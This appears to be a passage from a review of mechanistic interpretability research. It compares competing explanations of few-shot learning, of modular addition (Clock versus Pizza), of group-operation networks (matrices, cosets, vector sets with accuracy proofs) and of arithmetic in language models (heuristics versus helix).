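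A model with more than about 1 billion parameters can perform few-shot tasks almost as well without many of its strongest induction heads, provided it keeps its top function vector heads. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger claim that induction heads are the main cause of few-shot learning in models of this size. Grown and looped models rely more on induction heads, but they too lose more few-shot performance when function vector heads are removed than when induction heads are.

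The broader idea of induction has held up better than the heads that first illustrated it. Olsson and colleagues gave a few examples of more abstract matching, which they called "only suggestive" for in-context learning in general. Gao and Gao's reader heads perform such matching, but a standard induction score does not reliably find them.

It remains unclear how much this matching contributes when the answer, like "Cairo", is not already in the prompt. Researchers could test this by finding the heads that match on meaning, measuring their function vector scores, and testing the model without them on both kinds of task. If the same heads were necessary for both, function vectors and fuzzy induction might describe the same mechanism.

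## Arithmetic: cases where a second group found a different algorithm

Arithmetic is a good subject for testing claims about mechanisms because every question has a known answer and researchers can often try every possible input. Researchers have still disagreed about how networks do arithmetic. The simplest case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

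### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised its training pairs and learned to answer new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The team then worked out the network's method from its weights.

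In their account, the network places each number $a$ on a circle by storing $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the attention and MLP layers do with the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The last step gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

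On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the angle 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, a difference that is hard to detect. The network uses five circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so different wrong answers come close on each. Adding the five scores gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

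A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found that very similar networks learn a different method. None of these researchers had worked on the first study. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave every position equal weight. Both learned to place numbers on circles.

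The Clock algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. A network with fixed attention can only add the two input vectors before its MLP layer, and Zhong and colleagues found that such a network uses their midpoint instead.

On the clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15° from the centre. The numbers 4 and 9 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. This amounts to choosing a slice of the circle, hence the name Pizza. An MLP layer can double the angle approximately, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

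This method has a weakness when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the sums are different. The logits of the two algorithms differ accordingly:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The factor that the two formulas share equals 1 for the right answer, so a Clock network should give that answer the same logit however far apart $a$ and $b$ are, while a Pizza network should give it a lower logit when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call distance irrelevance. They take the standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the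 difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85.

As a second check, they measured how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two input vectors. A network that uses only the sum of the vectors should respond identically to both. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

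They also limited the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula still explained 75%, even though this network does not use the Clock. A fairly good fit can come from the part that two algorithms share. Much of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues, such as the circles in the embeddings and the cosines of the sum in the MLP layer, would also appear in a Pizza network. Their account still holds for networks with ordinary attention, but it does not describe how networks in general learn modular addition.

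When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Across all attention strengths, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and how they add is still unexplained.

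Two papers from 2026 have extended the trigonometric account to other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found periodic features and the same identities in an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* uses the account to design networks that are expected to skip the long memorisation phase, for example by making them combine their two inputs symmetrically. It also covers modular multiplication, which can use the same method because the non-zero numbers modulo a prime form a cycle under multiplication.

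### Matrices or cosets

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, a set in which any two elements can be combined and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Permutations, the ways of reordering a list, also form a group, but the order in which they are combined matters. There are 120 permutations of five items. Three teams have studied the same kind of network, which has one hidden layer and must predict the combination of two permutations.

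Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all groups. Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had also worked on the modular addition paper. In their account, the network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

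Here $\rho$ is a representation, a rule that assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the matrices reorder the entries of a list, the trace is the number of the five items that $c$ sends to the same place as the right answer does, so the right answer gets the maximum score of five. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the formula for the Clock.

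In their main network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. In the hidden layer, the matrix product accounted for only 11% of the variance in the largest group of neurons, but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. These results show that the network depends on information about the product, but they don't show that it gets this information by multiplying matrices.

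Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), none of whom had worked on the first study, repeated its set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even, and explained the network with cosets instead.

The six arrangements of the letters A, B and C illustrate what a coset is. The two that keep C in last place, ABC and BAC, form a subgroup, because combining their permutations never moves C. Swapping the last two places in both arrangements gives ACB and BCA, which form one kind of coset of the subgroup. Exchanging the letters B and C instead gives ACB and CAB, which form the other kind. Cosets of either kind divide the six arrangements into three pairs that do not overlap.

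| By the position of C | By the last letter |
|---|---|
| last: ABC, BAC | C: ABC, BAC |
| middle: ACB, BCA | B: ACB, CAB |
| first: CAB, CBA | A: BCA, CBA |

A neuron can use cosets to check one fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it takes the item in place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first permutation to act moves this item to place $j$, and the second moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 5. The item from place 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when $j = k$. All permutations with the same $j$ form a coset, and so do all those with the same $k$.

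In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron's input from one permutation is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the coset. The other permutation's input takes the same values with the signs reversed, so the two cancel only when $j = k$. A nonzero total rules out place 5. ReLU turns negative totals into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with reversed signs to detect those cases. With five starting places and five final ones, 25 such checks identify any permutation of five items.

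The team trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six items. Over 99% of the neurons followed cosets at least partly, and most did so almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that did not follow cosets lowered accuracy in only 2 of the 128 five-item networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes the second neuron unnecessary, reduced the loss further, a result the matrix account does not predict.

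The coset account also explains the best evidence for the matrix account, which is the fit between logits and traces. A network that checks where each item goes will give a candidate a higher score the more items the candidate sends to the right place. The trace measures the same thing, so the fit does not rule out the coset account.

The experiments by Stander and colleagues could not rule out alternatives to their coset account. When they swapped the network's two sets of input weights, accuracy fell to 1%. Reversing the sign of one set reduced it to 0%, while reversing both left it unchanged. These results fit the coset account, but a later team got similar results after making the same changes to a network that this account cannot describe.

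### Proving accuracy from an explanation

That team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), shared no authors with either earlier team. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, they found both earlier patterns in every network they examined, but argued that neither account explains how the neurons work together.

In their account, each group of neurons is built from a small set of vectors that the permutations only shuffle. For four items, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Every permutation of the items then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. For five items, there can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. If $B$ is the set of vectors, the score for a candidate $z$, given inputs $x$ and $y$, is

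$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^\top \rho(z)\, b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\big].$$

Here $a$ is a fixed vector that all these neurons share, and each pair $(b, b')$ has at least one neuron. Since the sum includes every pair $(b, b')$ and the inputs only shuffle the vectors, the score depends only on $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$, which is the identity permutation exactly when $z$ is the right answer. So if a network follows the formula exactly and gets one pair of inputs right, it will get every pair of inputs right.

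The account also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which they had left unexplained. The common representation needs 25 neurons because its smallest suitable set has 5 vectors, while the rare one needs 100 because its smallest set has 10.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each trained network:

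1. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They calculated its margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one.
3. They calculated the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. They counted a pair of inputs as proved if the margin was larger than this difference.

In a hypothetical example, if the margin is 8 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a poor explanation increases the difference, which lowers the accuracy that can be proved.

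They tried this on 100 networks trained on permutations of five items.

| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair of inputs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Proof from sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | – |

Running the model on every pair proves its accuracy without any explanation, so a proof that uses an explanation has to be faster to show that the explanation contributes something. Saving a second and a half matters for this reason, though it has no practical value.

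The average was 50.4% because the method proved nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation, either because $a$ varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors were missing. The average for the remaining 55 was 91.7%.

The 0% for cosets is only weak evidence against that account. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires worst-case assumptions about everything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also show that a neuron's inputs fit their description if and only if the inputs have both properties the earlier teams had found. The earlier teams had therefore described different features of the same neurons, whereas the rival explanations of the small XOR network assigned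 it different algorithms.

Jason Gross, a co-author, had already helped develop such proofs for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. He also worked on a 2024 study of modular addition, which found that the MLP neurons together approximate an integral. The integral's exact value is proportional to the Pizza formula, which gave the researchers a fast way to bound the network's error.

### Heuristics or a helix in language models

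Pretrained language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Two studies with no authors in common examined nearly the same models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) attributes the models' answers to a "bag of heuristics", a description others had already applied to Othello-GPT. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that the models use a version of the Clock algorithm.

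| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Tasks | addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | adding two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Mechanism | many neurons with narrow rules | rotation on a helix |
| Share explained | 96% of the right answer's relative logit (Llama3-8B circuit) | about 86% of the effect of patching a number's full activation (GPT-J) |

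The two percentages are not comparable. The 96% is the faithfulness of a circuit of whole attention heads and MLP layers, tested with mean ablation. This circuit shows where the model does arithmetic but not how. The evidence for heuristics comes from individual neurons in the later MLP layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Given "226 − 68 =", it and many other neurons each slightly raise the logit of 158. Other neurons follow different rules, such as responding when a number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. The 91% is a share of neurons, not of the model's behaviour. A neuron counted as a match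 if the prompts that activated it most overlapped with the rule's prompts by more than 60%.

Removing all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covers by 29% on average, from a starting level of 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Some neurons also did not activate on prompts where they should have. Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than prompts it got right, but together those neurons raised the right answer's logit less.

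Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent a number. They fitted the activations for each number $a$ with nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

With a single period $T$, this curve is an ordinary helix, which circles as it moves along a line. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. In 37 + 48 = 85, for example, 37 is at 252° on this circle and 48 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 lie.

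To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum and replaced the activation for the first number with the fitted helix for another number. This raised the logit of the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching the real activation. The best nine-dimensional summary from a standard statistical method raised it by 6.13. They then found that attention heads bring both helices to the last position, MLP layers 14–18 produce a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer.

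These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 will respond to even numbers, and one that reads the straight part of the helix can respond to a range. Many of the heuristics could therefore be individual steps in a calculation with helices. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute, but consider them only one component of a more complex mechanism.

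The helix for $a+b$ shows how GPT-J represents the sum, but not how it computes it. Many imperfect rules that each favour suitable answers could together produce the same helix. The helix is also weak evidence for the Clock algorithm, because the Pizza algorithm puts the sum on a circle too. The disagreement is over whether the middle layers apply one regular operation to all pairs of numbers or use many rules that each cover some pairs. The gaps that Nikankin and colleagues found favour the second view, at least for some neurons.

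The helix also works less well outside addition and subtraction. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, patching in the helix had a smaller effect than patching in the statistical summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models may use more structure for such tasks, so even if they are right about addition, their account does not replace the heuristics for all four operations.
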